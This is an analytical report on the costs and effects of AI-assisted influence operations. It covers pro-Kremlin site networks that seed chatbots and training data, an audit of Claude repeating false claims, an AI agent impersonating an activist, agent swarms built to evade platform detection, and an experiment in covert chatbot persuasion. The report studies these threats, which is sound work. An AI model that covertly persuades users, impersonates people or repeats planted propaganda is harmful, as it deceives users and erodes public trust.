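Sellers of fake engagement don't appear to be getting rich from it. Latvia's financial intelligence unit traced cryptocurrency payments and estimated that one Russia-based seller received about $265,000 in the two years to November 2025. The Russian network known as the Company spent more than that on placing articles in a single month. The fake accounts in the StratCom test mostly promoted commercial content or content connected to cryptocurrency scams, so cheap accounts probably help fraudsters and commercial sellers more often than political clients.

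**Partisans.** States try to gain the trust that genuine supporters already have in their own groups by posing as them. One Iranian network in Meta's report posed as American activists, students and designers, ran meme accounts and tagged real journalists and politicians. Its 31 Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers, and Meta reports no ad spending. AI can make such impersonation cheaper by helping a foreigner sound local, but joining a community still takes time.

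### Writing for search engines and chatbots

A page with no followers can also reach people if a search engine ranks it highly or an AI chatbot uses it to answer a question. According to Anthropic, LKM wrote its articles partly to raise its sites' authority in search rankings, and most of them drew little engagement.

The largest known example is the Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 pro-Kremlin sites that pose as news outlets. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, an audit for NewsGuard (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), reports that the network published 6.3 million articles in 2025 repeating 115 false claims. At the earlier price of $0.0006 per article from a cheap model, the text would cost about $3,800. If domains cost $10 a year each, they would add about $3,000. Hosting would cost more, but the total would probably still be far below the $300,000 or more that the Company often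 spent on placements in a month.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think the network's main audience is software that collects text for AI companies, citing its copied articles, awkward page design and few human visitors. A chatbot's developer may include the pages in the data used to train its next model, or the chatbot may find them when it searches the web to answer a question.

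NewsGuard's audit bears on web search. In late April 2026, Marchl and colleagues tested the free version of Claude on ten false claims from Russian sources and ten from pro-Iranian ones. They asked about each claim in three ways:

- as a neutral user who wants to know the facts
- as a user who assumes the claim is true and asks for details
- as a propagandist who wants help spreading it

The first two represent typical users and make up 20 prompts per country. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in three of its 20 answers (15%), citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven audits between March 2025 and February 2026, it had cited such media for 4% of similar prompts. It repeated pro-Iranian claims in four of 20 answers. Of the propagandist's ten prompts per country, two succeeded for Russia and none for Iran.

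In one case Claude confirmed a claim that 450 Ukrainians die each month crossing the Tisza river into Hungary to avoid conscription. The claim came from a Russian operation that impersonates credible sources, and 11 Pravda sites had repeated it. Claude cited one of those sites and an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that gave a different figure.

With only three such answers in a sample of 20, the 95% confidence interval around 15% is wide, running from about 3% to 38%. If the true rate were still 4%, a sample of that size would contain three or more such answers about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because the audit asked about each claim twice and the claims differed from those in earlier audits. The result is some evidence of a rise, but it doesn't establish how large the rise was.

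Anthropic asked NewsGuard for its methodology on 1 May and received it, but had not answered NewsGuard's questions by publication on 4 May. Marchl and colleagues mention speculation that Anthropic had reduced the computing effort behind each answer. Marc Faddoul, director of the research group AI Forensics, suggested that news coverage of the Pravda network may have pushed its sites up in search results, which would have helped to distribute the network's content.

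The audit covered only Claude, so it can't show whether other chatbots changed over the same period. NewsGuard has tested nine others since July 2024, and Claude repeated the fewest false claims in all seven earlier audits. A weakness in Claude is therefore unlikely to be unique to it.

The number of people reached this way may be small. If 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a claim and it confirms the claim to 15% of them, the operator reaches 1,500 people, which would cost about a dollar in advertising at StratCom's rate. But those people asked the question and may trust the source of the answer, so each could be worth far more than an ad view. The audit does not measure how many real users ask about such claims.

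States gain most from this route because they have particular claims to spread, they don't need each page to earn money, and outlets such as RT already appear in search results. Firms can also sell them the service, as Clock Tower X did for Israel. A content farm gains less, since a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may never open the page with the ads. A lone partisan could afford the text and a few domains, but would have to compete with networks of hundreds of sites. The route probably works best for new or obscure claims, which few reliable pages cover.

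### Can AI agents cut the cost of distribution?

Accounts are cheap to buy, but somebody has to run them. In a hypothetical example, a worker paid $875 a month runs 20 accounts, so the labor costs about $44 per account. If AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own, let the same worker supervise 1,000 accounts, that cost falls to about $0.88. This would save much more than any further fall in the price of text.

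Schroeder and colleagues describe how this could happen through what they call a malicious AI swarm, in which each agent keeps a lasting identity and memory and the group pursues a shared goal with little human oversight. The agents could find receptive communities, adapt to each one's language, test many versions of a message and spread whichever did best. They contrast this with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, where 1% of users saw 70% of the content. They present most of the harms as conditional and don't measure how common the mechanism is.

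Evidence from 2026 shows parts of that mechanism. Every influence network that Meta disclosed in August used generative AI in some form, from profile pictures to largely automated production. The Israeli network's automated comments were both content and a means of distribution. In the exiled Iranian movement's operation, Anthropic found software that ran groups of Instagram accounts on coordinated schedules, and an agent whose stored instructions let it keep producing content without a person directing each session. The operation's impersonation accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once, which is automated distribution on a very small scale.

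Meta has not yet seen attackers use agents extensively. It says platform defences remain the bottleneck because it finds networks through their behaviour and technical traces, not by judging how convincing their posts are, but it expects the defenders' advantage to be temporary. Schroeder and colleagues warn that agents that vary their timing and tone could weaken some of the signals Meta relies on. Accounts that last longer would spread the cost of building an audience over more posts.

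Cheaper accounts would not make everyone easier to reach, however. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI posts flood people's feeds, users and ranking systems may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and fame. An anonymous network would then need more followers to get the same attention, while the existing audiences of state broadcasters and well-known influencers would become more valuable.

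## Check whether more content changes more minds

A content farm earns money from views, whether viewers believe the post, laugh at it or argue with it. A state or a partisan needs viewers to adopt a different belief, or at least to think that many other people hold it. A contractor needs figures for its next report, and it can get those just as well from content that persuades nobody.

An estimate of how many minds an operation changes has four factors:

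minds changed = people shown the message × share who pay attention × share of those who change their minds × share of the changes that last.

A farm's income depends only on the first two. Most experiments measure the third, because the researchers pay participants to read or talk.

### Articles and repeated posts

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested propaganda written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on 8,221 American adults in December 2021. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each subject. Among people who had read nothing on a subject, 24.4% agreed with the original article's main claim. Agreement was 47.4% among readers of the original and 43.5% among readers of GPT-3's versions, so GPT-3's articles raised agreement 83% as much as the originals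 did.

Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended claim. Without them, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was not significantly different from the result for the original propaganda. Agreement reached 52.7% when the researchers also improved the instructions and counted only the best article on each subject. But they used readers' answers to pick the best articles, so an operator would have to pay for a similar test to do the same.

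Later models added little persuasive power to this kind of text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, showed 25,982 people a total of 720 messages from 24 models, and the largest models were barely more persuasive than ones a tenth of their size. Readers of DC Weekly, the Russian-run site, were also about equally persuaded before and after it adopted AI. An operator who replaces writers with AI and reaches the same readers therefore saves money but changes about as many minds as before.

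More posts could still help through repetition, because people tend to find a claim more believable after seeing it several times. Identical copies look like the work of one source, but AI can reword a message many times to avoid this. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of rewording in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, using posts from two American campaigns, one claiming that an election was stolen and one that a pandemic was planned. Each of 1,200 participants saw identical copies, versions reworded by ChatGPT or unrelated posts.

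Neither reworded posts nor identical copies significantly raised belief in the claims across all participants. Reworded posts raised participants' estimate of how widely others held the view by 1.7 points, and identical copies raised it by 1.2. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the difference between the two increases was not (p = 0.487). The experiment is therefore some evidence that repetition makes a claim look slightly more popular, but very weak evidence that AI rewording does this better than copying.

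Partisans may gain a little more. In an unplanned comparison, reworded posts raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats, who believed it less to begin with. Identical copies, but not reworded ones, made people less willing to share the posts. Participants saw the posts in a single session, so months of exposure might have a larger effect. But seven of the ten posts repeated the message, far more than most people would see in an ordinary feed.

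### Conversations

Conversation has larger effects, and the amount of text does matter there. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a person or an AI system tried to change the participant's view on a British policy question. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved attitudes by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved attitudes by 4.6 points more than they did.

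The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost their lead over debaters who had trained against them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so an operator with a false story loses little persuasive power by inventing evidence.

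AI also outperformed professional canvassers in another experiment, where each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Operators gain little persuasive power by hiding that they use AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot had the same persuasive effect whether it introduced itself as a person or as an AI. *Just the Facts* (2026) used AI conversations to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, but removing the AI's facts and counterarguments did.

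### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of those participants had agreed to a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks for users to get used to it, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

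The covert campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more precise index of three questions, the campaign's effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the conversation's was 0.36, about ten times as large.

The researchers' other estimates allow a rough breakdown of that gap:

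- **Exposure.** Only about half of the covert group received the argument because of the experiment. Among those people, the effect was about 0.068, twice the average for the whole group.
- **Time.** Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last day before the survey, the effect on those who received the argument was about 0.14, twice as large again.
- **Strength.** The remaining factor of about 2.6 probably reflects a weaker message. The covert chatbot typically devoted 54 words of a conversation to basic income, against 212 in the open one.

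The second step is the least certain. The researchers made that comparison after seeing the results, and the effect was only 0.087 for openings in the last week.

More exposure did not make the chatbot much more persuasive either. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views moved no further. Both averages are small, so the experiment can't rule out an effect from dozens of conversations. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to recommend it.

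A company that runs a chatbot has better access to people than most manipulators ever will, which makes the weak result more striking. But the person behind a fake account in a political group can bring up politics at any time and has no brand to protect. The clearest case is the exiled Iranian movement's AI agent, which talked to a real activist's contacts about politics. Its conversations would fall somewhere between the covert and open ones.

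| Study | What participants did | Effect at the end | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein, Chao and colleagues | Read one GPT-3 article | 19 points more agreement | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | Talked to a chatbot about college fees for undocumented immigrants | About 13 points more support | About 5 points after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Talked to AI about a British policy | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
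| Velez and colleagues, open | Had one persuasive conversation | 21 points more support | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | Used a chatbot for eight weeks | 1 point more support | Not measured |

Most rows give the share of people who agree, but the third gives the average position on a scale, so the sizes are only roughly comparable. In the studies that followed up with participants, most of the effect had disappeared. A state that wants to influence a vote therefore has to reach people shortly before it or keep reaching them, and it pays for distribution each time.

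### What it costs to change a mind

Chen and colleagues measured the cost of the first step, getting someone to talk. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to chat with an AI, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents to run the model. If running the model had been free, the total cost would have been 1.4% lower.

The researchers assumed that 5% of these people would still have changed their minds about a month later, which gives a cost of $74 per changed mind. Paying people to talk lowered the cost to between $48 and $53, but few people were willing. When the researchers offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to a million people would produce about 8,800 conversations and 440 changed minds.

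The researchers estimated that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per changed mind, but that figure depends heavily on how much of an ad's effect persists outside surveys, where people don't have to watch it. They asked 12 experts and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer, 14%, would reduce the cost to about $7. The researchers did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. A fairer comparison would probably favour ordinary ads over the chatbot, at least with the models of early 2025.

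Models have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that they now outperform standard campaign advertisements. If a newer chatbot were twice as persuasive, the $74 would fall to $37, still about five times the $7 estimate for ads.

The saving is much greater for an operator who already has people to talk to. A 14-minute conversation, the median length in the debating experiments, would cost $1.28 in wages at the hourly rate Musser used for Russian propagandists. If the operator also had to buy the listener's attention for $3.63, using AI would cut the total from $4.91 to $3.68, or 25%. An operator who takes over an activist's contacts pays nothing for attention, so using AI would save 96%. Cheap text can therefore change more minds in private conversations among people who trust each other, but few operators have such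 contacts.

### The case that supply isn't the problem

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, argue that people's attention and demand for misinformation limit its effect far more than supply does. The internet already has plenty of false stories that hardly anybody reads, and people who read many of them tend to seek them out because the stories fit what they already think. More supply therefore matters only if some demand is unmet.

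They think better quality wouldn't change this much, because a misleading caption on a real photograph is often enough to mislead people. They also point out that persuasion is difficult even for campaigns with huge budgets. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Another experiment showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. That experiment is a better test of volume than the chatbot experiment, in which basic income was mentioned only a few times.

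Most exposed operations got little engagement, which fits this argument, although AI companies banned some of them early. But much of the evidence comes from American elections, where voters know the parties and both sides advertise heavily. Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic countries and accept that AI content could have more effect where few other messages circulate. Those conditions apply to some of Russia's operations in Africa and to new claims that few reliable pages cover. Small languages and narrow subjects also have unmet demand, because human writers were too expensive. Cheap content should have its largest effects in these settings rather than in a presidential election.

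Experiments may also miss slow change. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) calls the effect on political attitudes the most fiercely debated question in the field, and cites longitudinal studies that support a long-term influence, including studies of tabloid campaigns and hostility to the EU in England. Tabloids and state broadcasters can reach the same audience for years, but a network of throwaway accounts can't.

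This evidence does not ease concerns about content farms, which need demand for gossip and outrage rather than for a particular lie. Traffic to low-quality AI sites quadrupled in a year, according to the advertising data discussed earlier, though the added readers may have come from other sources.

### Harm without persuasion

Critics of the sceptics reply that manipulation can succeed without changing anyone's mind about the issue. It can distract people, make a fringe view look popular or leave people unsure what to trust.

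A comment under somebody else's post reaches that post's audience. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) tested how such comments affected about a million Facebook users who saw posts from an American racial justice organisation. The posts appeared with two supportive comments from real users, two opposing ones, one of each, or none. Compared with no comments, opposing ones raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and clicks on the link by 15%. In a separate survey experiment, similar comments made attitudes less progressive and cut donations to the organisation by 7.2%.

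Two comments drafted by AI and checked by a person would cost about 20 cents, but their effect would probably be smaller than in the survey, which showed the comments to everybody. On Facebook, only about three in every 1,000 users opened the post far enough to see what the comments said. The researchers also hid new comments as they arrived, whereas an operator's two would often compete with hundreds. The opposing comments also sent the organisation more visitors. A farm would welcome the extra engagement on its own posts, since it earns as much from critics' views as from supporters', but a state attacking an opponent would be giving that opponent a larger audience.

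Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms could create a false consensus by making a view seem widely shared. The rewording experiment offers some support for this mechanism, but the effect was small. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities of such swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched". If the swarms work, they will be worth most to states and partisans, who can use the appearance of support even where they can't win real support.

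**Loss of trust.** Suppose 95 of the 100 political videos a person sees are genuine, and the person can't tell which. Any one of them is 95% likely to be real. If the feed adds 90 fakes, the figure falls to 50%, even if the person never believes a fake. A politician caught on a genuine recording can then dismiss it as AI-generated.

Simon and Altay answer that people instead rely on a few sources they know, and will believe a shaky phone video if the BBC has authenticated it. Both authors think flooding is a concern where people don't know whom to trust and have little control over what they see, so the disagreement is partly about how common that situation is. They also cite a finding that people across 40 countries were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. This supports the other side, because a flood of fakes could make that error worse.

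In the opinion article *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon also sees declining trust as a greater danger than swung elections. He puts much of the blame on careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations, which no estimate of manipulators' budgets would capture.

The actors who gain from lost trust may not be the ones who paid for the fakes. Content farms publish fakes for advertising money, and a government that wants its citizens to doubt everything they see benefits without paying for them. Analysts will miss this gain if they count only what that government spends on content, and they will overrate the government's own operation if they credit the gain to it.

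## Compare the actors and forecast the mix and scale

The table collects the earlier estimates of what each actor spends, where its money comes from and what it needs from an audience. Figures marked "guess" come from illustrative examples rather than accounts or price lists.

| | Content farm | State | Partisan | Influence firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation share | 0.8 if it used to pay writers (guess); 0.06 to 0.19 for a one-person page that already uses AI | 0.04 to 0.24 if it buys placements; 0.35 to 0.7 if it employs commenters (guess) | 0.8 of a volunteer's hours (guess) | 0.05 to 0.2 of a campaign's price |
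| Distribution cost | Little when a platform recommends a post, otherwise ads, new accounts or bought websites | $50 to $10,000 per placed article; almost nothing extra on its own broadcaster | The volunteer's time | Cents per fake account, about $0.70 per thousand ad views |
| Income or funding | Website ads, platform payments, audience sales, courses | Government budget | Free labour, donations, some platform payments | Client fees |
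| Exposure to payment rules | High on Facebook and YouTube, low for farms with their own websites | Almost none | High for the few who live off payments | Low |
| What it needs from an audience | Views | Belief, attention or an official reaction | Belief and votes | Figures for a report |

The two ranges in the state column come from the Russian network known as the Company, which buys placements, and the Internet Research Agency, which employed commenters.

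### Three scenarios

One formula can cover both the fixed-budget rule and the break-even rule. Suppose generation becomes 90% cheaper, and let *s* be the generation share before that. Let *d* be the factor by which distribution costs change, and let *k* be the fraction of the operator's money that remains. Output then changes by the factor

*k* / (0.1*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)).

For a state, a partisan or a firm, *k* is the fraction of the budget remaining, so it stays at 1 in all three scenarios. For a content farm, *k* is the fraction of its income per view remaining. With free entry and unchanged total views, the number of posts is proportional to income per view divided by cost.

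| Operator | Generation 90% cheaper | Also with distribution costs doubled | Also with platform payments withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm that used to pay writers | 3.6 times | 2.1 times | 0 to 3.6 times |
| Volunteer partisan | 3.6 times | 2.1 times | 3.6 times |
| State with paid commenters | 1.5 to 2.7 times | 0.7 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2.7 times |
| State that buys placements | 1.04 to 1.3 times | 0.5 to 0.6 times | 1.04 to 1.3 times |
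| Influence firm | 1.05 to 1.2 times | 0.5 to 0.6 times | 1.05 to 1.2 times |

The last column leaves distribution costs as they were. The farm's result depends on how much of its income came from platform payments. A farm that earns only from platform payments has to stop, while one that earns only from ads on its own website loses nothing. If payments made up 80% of its income, *k* is 0.2 and the farm publishes 0.7 times as many posts as before AI. For the $10 post used earlier, cheaper generation cuts the break-even point from 5,000 views to 1,400, but only to 2,400 if distribution costs also double. If distribution costs stay the same but the farm loses 80% of its income, the break-even point rises to 7,000 views.

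A farm with a generation share of 0.8 could lose 72% of its income per view and still publish as much as it did before AI. Payment rules therefore have to remove most of a farm's income to undo the effect of cheap generation.

Volunteers and farms that used to pay writers gain more output than firms and placement-buying states, whether or not distribution costs double. If distribution costs do double, only operators with a generation share above about 0.53 still gain output. Firms and placement-buying states can't be ranked against each other because their ranges overlap.

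Withdrawing payments can move farms from first place to last in the ranking. The order also changes if the actors are ranked by money, since the Company would save more than the Sri Lankan Facebook network earns. But a rise of only 4% to 28% in the Company's other costs would cancel that saving, while the farm's distribution costs would have to rise by 360% to have the same effect.

The forecast also depends on its starting date, because farms have already taken most of their gain from cheap text and images. Another 90% fall in generation costs would raise the output of a one-person image page that already uses AI by only about 6%, and that of a page publishing cheap video clips by about 21%. Over the next two years, more growth is likely to come from new entrants, video and cheaper distribution than from existing text farms.

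### How the 2023 forecast turned out

In January 2023 Goldstein and colleagues listed seven ways language models might change influence operations. They gave no probabilities for these changes, so the scores below are rough.

| What they expected | What had happened by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Lone operators, marketing agencies and an exiled movement were using AI | More kinds, yes; more in total, probably |
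| Outsourced firms become more important | Firms for hire appeared in many exposed cases | Yes, though AI may not be the cause |
| Campaigns grow in scale | Single operators published thousands of articles | Yes |
| Existing tactics get cheaper | Operators used AI to translate, rewrite and caption | Yes |
| New tactics emerge | An AI agent impersonated an activist in live conversations | Yes, but few known cases |
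| Messages become more persuasive | Conversations did, articles hardly | Partly |
| Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Only the discovered cases are known | Impossible to score |

States or their media ran four of the nine influence cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, commercial operators ran three, and partisans ran two. Most of the nine belonged to organisations that existed before they adopted AI. The lone Bangladeshi operator is the clearest newcomer. Nobody counted such operators before 2023, so there is no baseline for judging whether their number has grown.

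Goldstein and colleagues also noted that political actors were turning to influence firms regardless of AI, so the growth of these firms is weak evidence that AI favours them. Their more specific warning, that marketing firms would probably get access to AI models because most of their work is legitimate, did come true. Anthropic found political work alongside ordinary marketing at both the French agency LKM and the Kenyan operator.

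In October 2025, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI reported that the malicious users it banned kept adding AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. That fits the prediction that AI would make existing tactics cheaper better than the prediction that it would enable new ones. The exiled Iranian movement is an exception. Besides imitating the activist, its operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Goldstein and colleagues had expected AI to make such personal targeting affordable.

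The 2023 forecast was about text for an audience and did not list AI's use in running an organisation, such as writing staff contracts or reports to superiors. Anyone who relied on it would have missed savings on managers and analysts, which could be larger for a state than savings on writers.

Researchers had expected AI to make campaigns more sophisticated, but Graphika found in November 2025 that it had mainly increased their speed and scale. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* partly disagrees. The contractor studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and argues that operators now use AI images and translation to stand out from low-quality content. Both could be right, since Graphika looked at particular campaigns and Two Six at accounts that its software had classified as inauthentic. Two Six also offers its full findings to potential clients,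 so its conclusions need independent checking.

The 2023 forecast also suggested that AI would work best in languages common in its training data. That limit now seems weaker. Operators have published in Bengali and used Syrian dialect, and LKM worked in about 20 languages.

**How easily they are found.** Goldstein and colleagues reasoned that AI would end the identical posts that often give a campaign away. But LKM's sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Other operators may have avoided such mistakes and gone unreported.

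Goldstein and colleagues made another prediction that is just as hard to check. In *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, they expected propagandists to turn to open models if companies restricted the best ones. Yet Iranian institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* reports that a China-linked campaign used ChatGPT to attack American data centres. These cases show that some state operators still choose commercial models, but not how many others have switched to open ones.

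In OpenAI's first report on influence operations, published in May 2024, no operation rose above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, according to The Decoder. Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale and was then an investigator at OpenAI, said in remarks carried by LAist that AI helped operators with volume and translation but didn't solve their main problem, which was distribution. In June 2026 OpenAI put the data-centre campaign in Category One and found no evidence of meaningful breakout.

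The two operations that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 reached Categories Five and Four, but Johnson reports that few others rise above One or Two. Both operations got their material into established media, though the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions. The improvement in reach therefore supports Nimmo's view more than it contradicts it.

### Production, attention and persuasion

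In October 2026 DiResta, a co-author of the 2023 forecast, distinguished production, where AI can help, from persuasion, where the effect of foreign campaigns is still an open question. Her first example is Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft campaign doctrine and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. Using AI this way can save an institution months of staff time even if it persuades no readers.

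This distinction strongly affects the ranking. States and firms have well-documented gains in production, but an analyst can't estimate their gains in influence by assuming that each post changes a fixed number of minds. The experiments on articles support DiResta's caution because AI text persuaded people about as well as human text, and the extra copies still needed readers.

However, an operation may not need to persuade anybody. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University argue this in an interview with Dean Jackson, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026). They and their colleagues studied 11 invented stories about President Zelensky's supposed luxury purchases, which the pro-Russian campaign Storm-1516 spread over a year and a half. Each story contained an unusual word, such as "Cartier", which almost nobody had mentioned together with Zelensky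 until the campaign claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on the brand's jewellery.

The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelensky that also contained the story's keyword. That share was close to zero in the weeks before a story appeared and averaged about 8% in the week afterwards. Linvill argues that changing what people talk about can matter as much as changing what they think, because policymakers may mistake the conversation for public opinion.

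This is stronger evidence of reach than a count of followers or articles, because the earlier weeks provide a baseline. But 8% is not the share of people who believed the story, because a count of this kind includes users who repeat a word to mock or debunk the claim, and possibly fake accounts. The 11 stories were well documented, so they may have spread further than the campaign's other made-up stories. If each one held 8% of the conversation for one week and then disappeared, the 11 together would make up about 1% of the conversation over the 18 months.

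The study doesn't isolate AI's contribution either. According to Linvill, the campaign usually relied on influencers to distribute a story to communities that wanted to believe it. Cheaper generation could give Storm-1516 more stories to try, but each would compete for the same influencers and the same conversation.

Views can exaggerate attention too. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* reports that narratives from Iranian accounts drew an estimated 224 million views after the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, but just over 126,000 engagements, or about one per 1,800 views. StratCom's paid advertisements got roughly one like per thousand views. At the price StratCom found for fake views on X, 224 million would cost about €14,000. There is no evidence that Iran bought any, but at that price a view count alone is poor evidence of influence.

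Chatbots may bring attention to a claim even without a large social media audience. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video, probably made with AI, falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's falsehoods. Its author, Jessica Brandt, argues that a chatbot can give a claim more credibility than any social media post could. No figure is available for how many people received the false answers.

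*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites aimed at important races for the US House of Representatives. ChatGPT drew on these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. A state or a partisan can reach readers this way without paying for an audience, but they depend on ranking decisions that a search company can change overnight.

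### Why public counts mislead

The sites in Huo's investigation have no known owner. They look partisan, but a firm could have built them for a client, so an analyst can't yet assign them to an actor. Covert operators try to make attribution this hard. Content farms have much less reason to hide from advertisers and readers, since they need to be seen to earn money.

Suppose there are 10,000 commercial farm sites and 1,000 covert sites. If researchers find 30% of the farms and 10% of the covert sites, they will list 3,000 and 100. Profit-driven sites will then make up 97% of the list but 91% of all sites. If better detection later lets the researchers find 20% of the covert sites, the number listed will double to 200 even if nobody has built a new one.

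Counts also differ in what they count:

- The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so a count of banned accounts would turn one person into 29.
- Sadek and Turner found more than 300 accounts and other assets promoting AI-made political commentators, as they describe in *Pundit by Prompt* (2026). The number of people behind them may be much smaller.
- Anthropic found the Kenyan operator through a tip from OpenAI, which had seen the same operator return to its own service. If both companies report a case like this, a simple total will count it twice.
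- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, but these include scams and hacking as well as influence operations.

Better detection could explain part of almost any increase in recorded misuse. Detection can also get worse, because software that recognises current AI text may miss text from later models. Each forecast should therefore name the count it predicts and who publishes it, and the forecast no longer applies if the counting method changes.

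### Four conditions for the forecasts

The probabilities below are judgements, rounded to the nearest five percentage points. Each condition is something outsiders could check by the end of 2028.

| Condition | Probability | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Payment rules:** Meta bars mass-produced AI content from Facebook payments, even if it is original | 50% | Meta penalises copying, but not generation from scratch |
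| **Video price:** a major provider sells 720p video with sound for $0.01 a second or less | 60% | Google's lowest price is $0.05 |
| **Human review:** in at least half the influence operations that AI companies describe in 2028, nobody approves each post | 50% | At least two of Anthropic's nine cases were largely automatic |
| **Agents:** a company documents AI agents running at least 1,000 accounts without a person directing each session | 60% | Meta had not seen attackers use agents extensively |

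Meta has reasons both to restrict mass-produced content and to leave it alone. YouTube and X already have rules against some of it, and public criticism of Facebook's payments is growing. But AI images keep people on the site, and Meta would have to decide where ordinary use of AI ends and mass production begins.

If Google's lowest video price keeps falling at its recent pace, it will drop below one cent a second well before the end of 2028. The probability of a drop below one cent by then is only 60%, because the price of the best models barely moved and Google is raising some other prices. At one cent a second, an eight-second clip would cost $0.08 to generate and $0.09 to check, and a usable clip would cost about $0.23 instead of $0.65. Checking would become the larger part of the cost, so human review would constrain video production, which it hardly does now.

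### Forecasts to the end of 2028

Each forecast depends most on one of the four conditions, so the table gives the forecast's probability overall, if that condition holds, and if it fails.

| Forecast | Overall | Condition | If it holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actors:** Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic together disclose more separate influence operations in 2028 than in 2026 | 70% | Human review | 80% | 60% |
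| **Volume of sites:** NewsGuard lists at least 10,000 AI content farm sites | 75% | Payment rules | 80% | 70% |
| **Volume of video:** low-quality AI videos exceed 30% of those YouTube shows to new users | 50% | Video price | 60% | 35% |
| **Profit-driven share:** at least 80% of the sites on NewsGuard's list have no known link to an influence operation | 85% | Payment rules | 90% | 80% |
| **Typical reach:** at least two-thirds of the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic rate in 2027 and 2028 stay in Category Three or below | 85% | Agents | 80% | 90% |
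| **Highest reach:** at least one of those operations reaches Category Six | 30% | Agents | 40% | 15% |

**Actors.** One person can already run an operation that once needed an office, and more will try if they don't have to read every post. The main reason for doubt is that disclosure depends on the companies. A firm that cuts its investigations team will report fewer operations, and skilled newcomers may use open models that nobody monitors. If the 2028 total, after removing duplicates, is no higher than the 2026 total, the forecast was wrong, though the real number of operators may still have grown.

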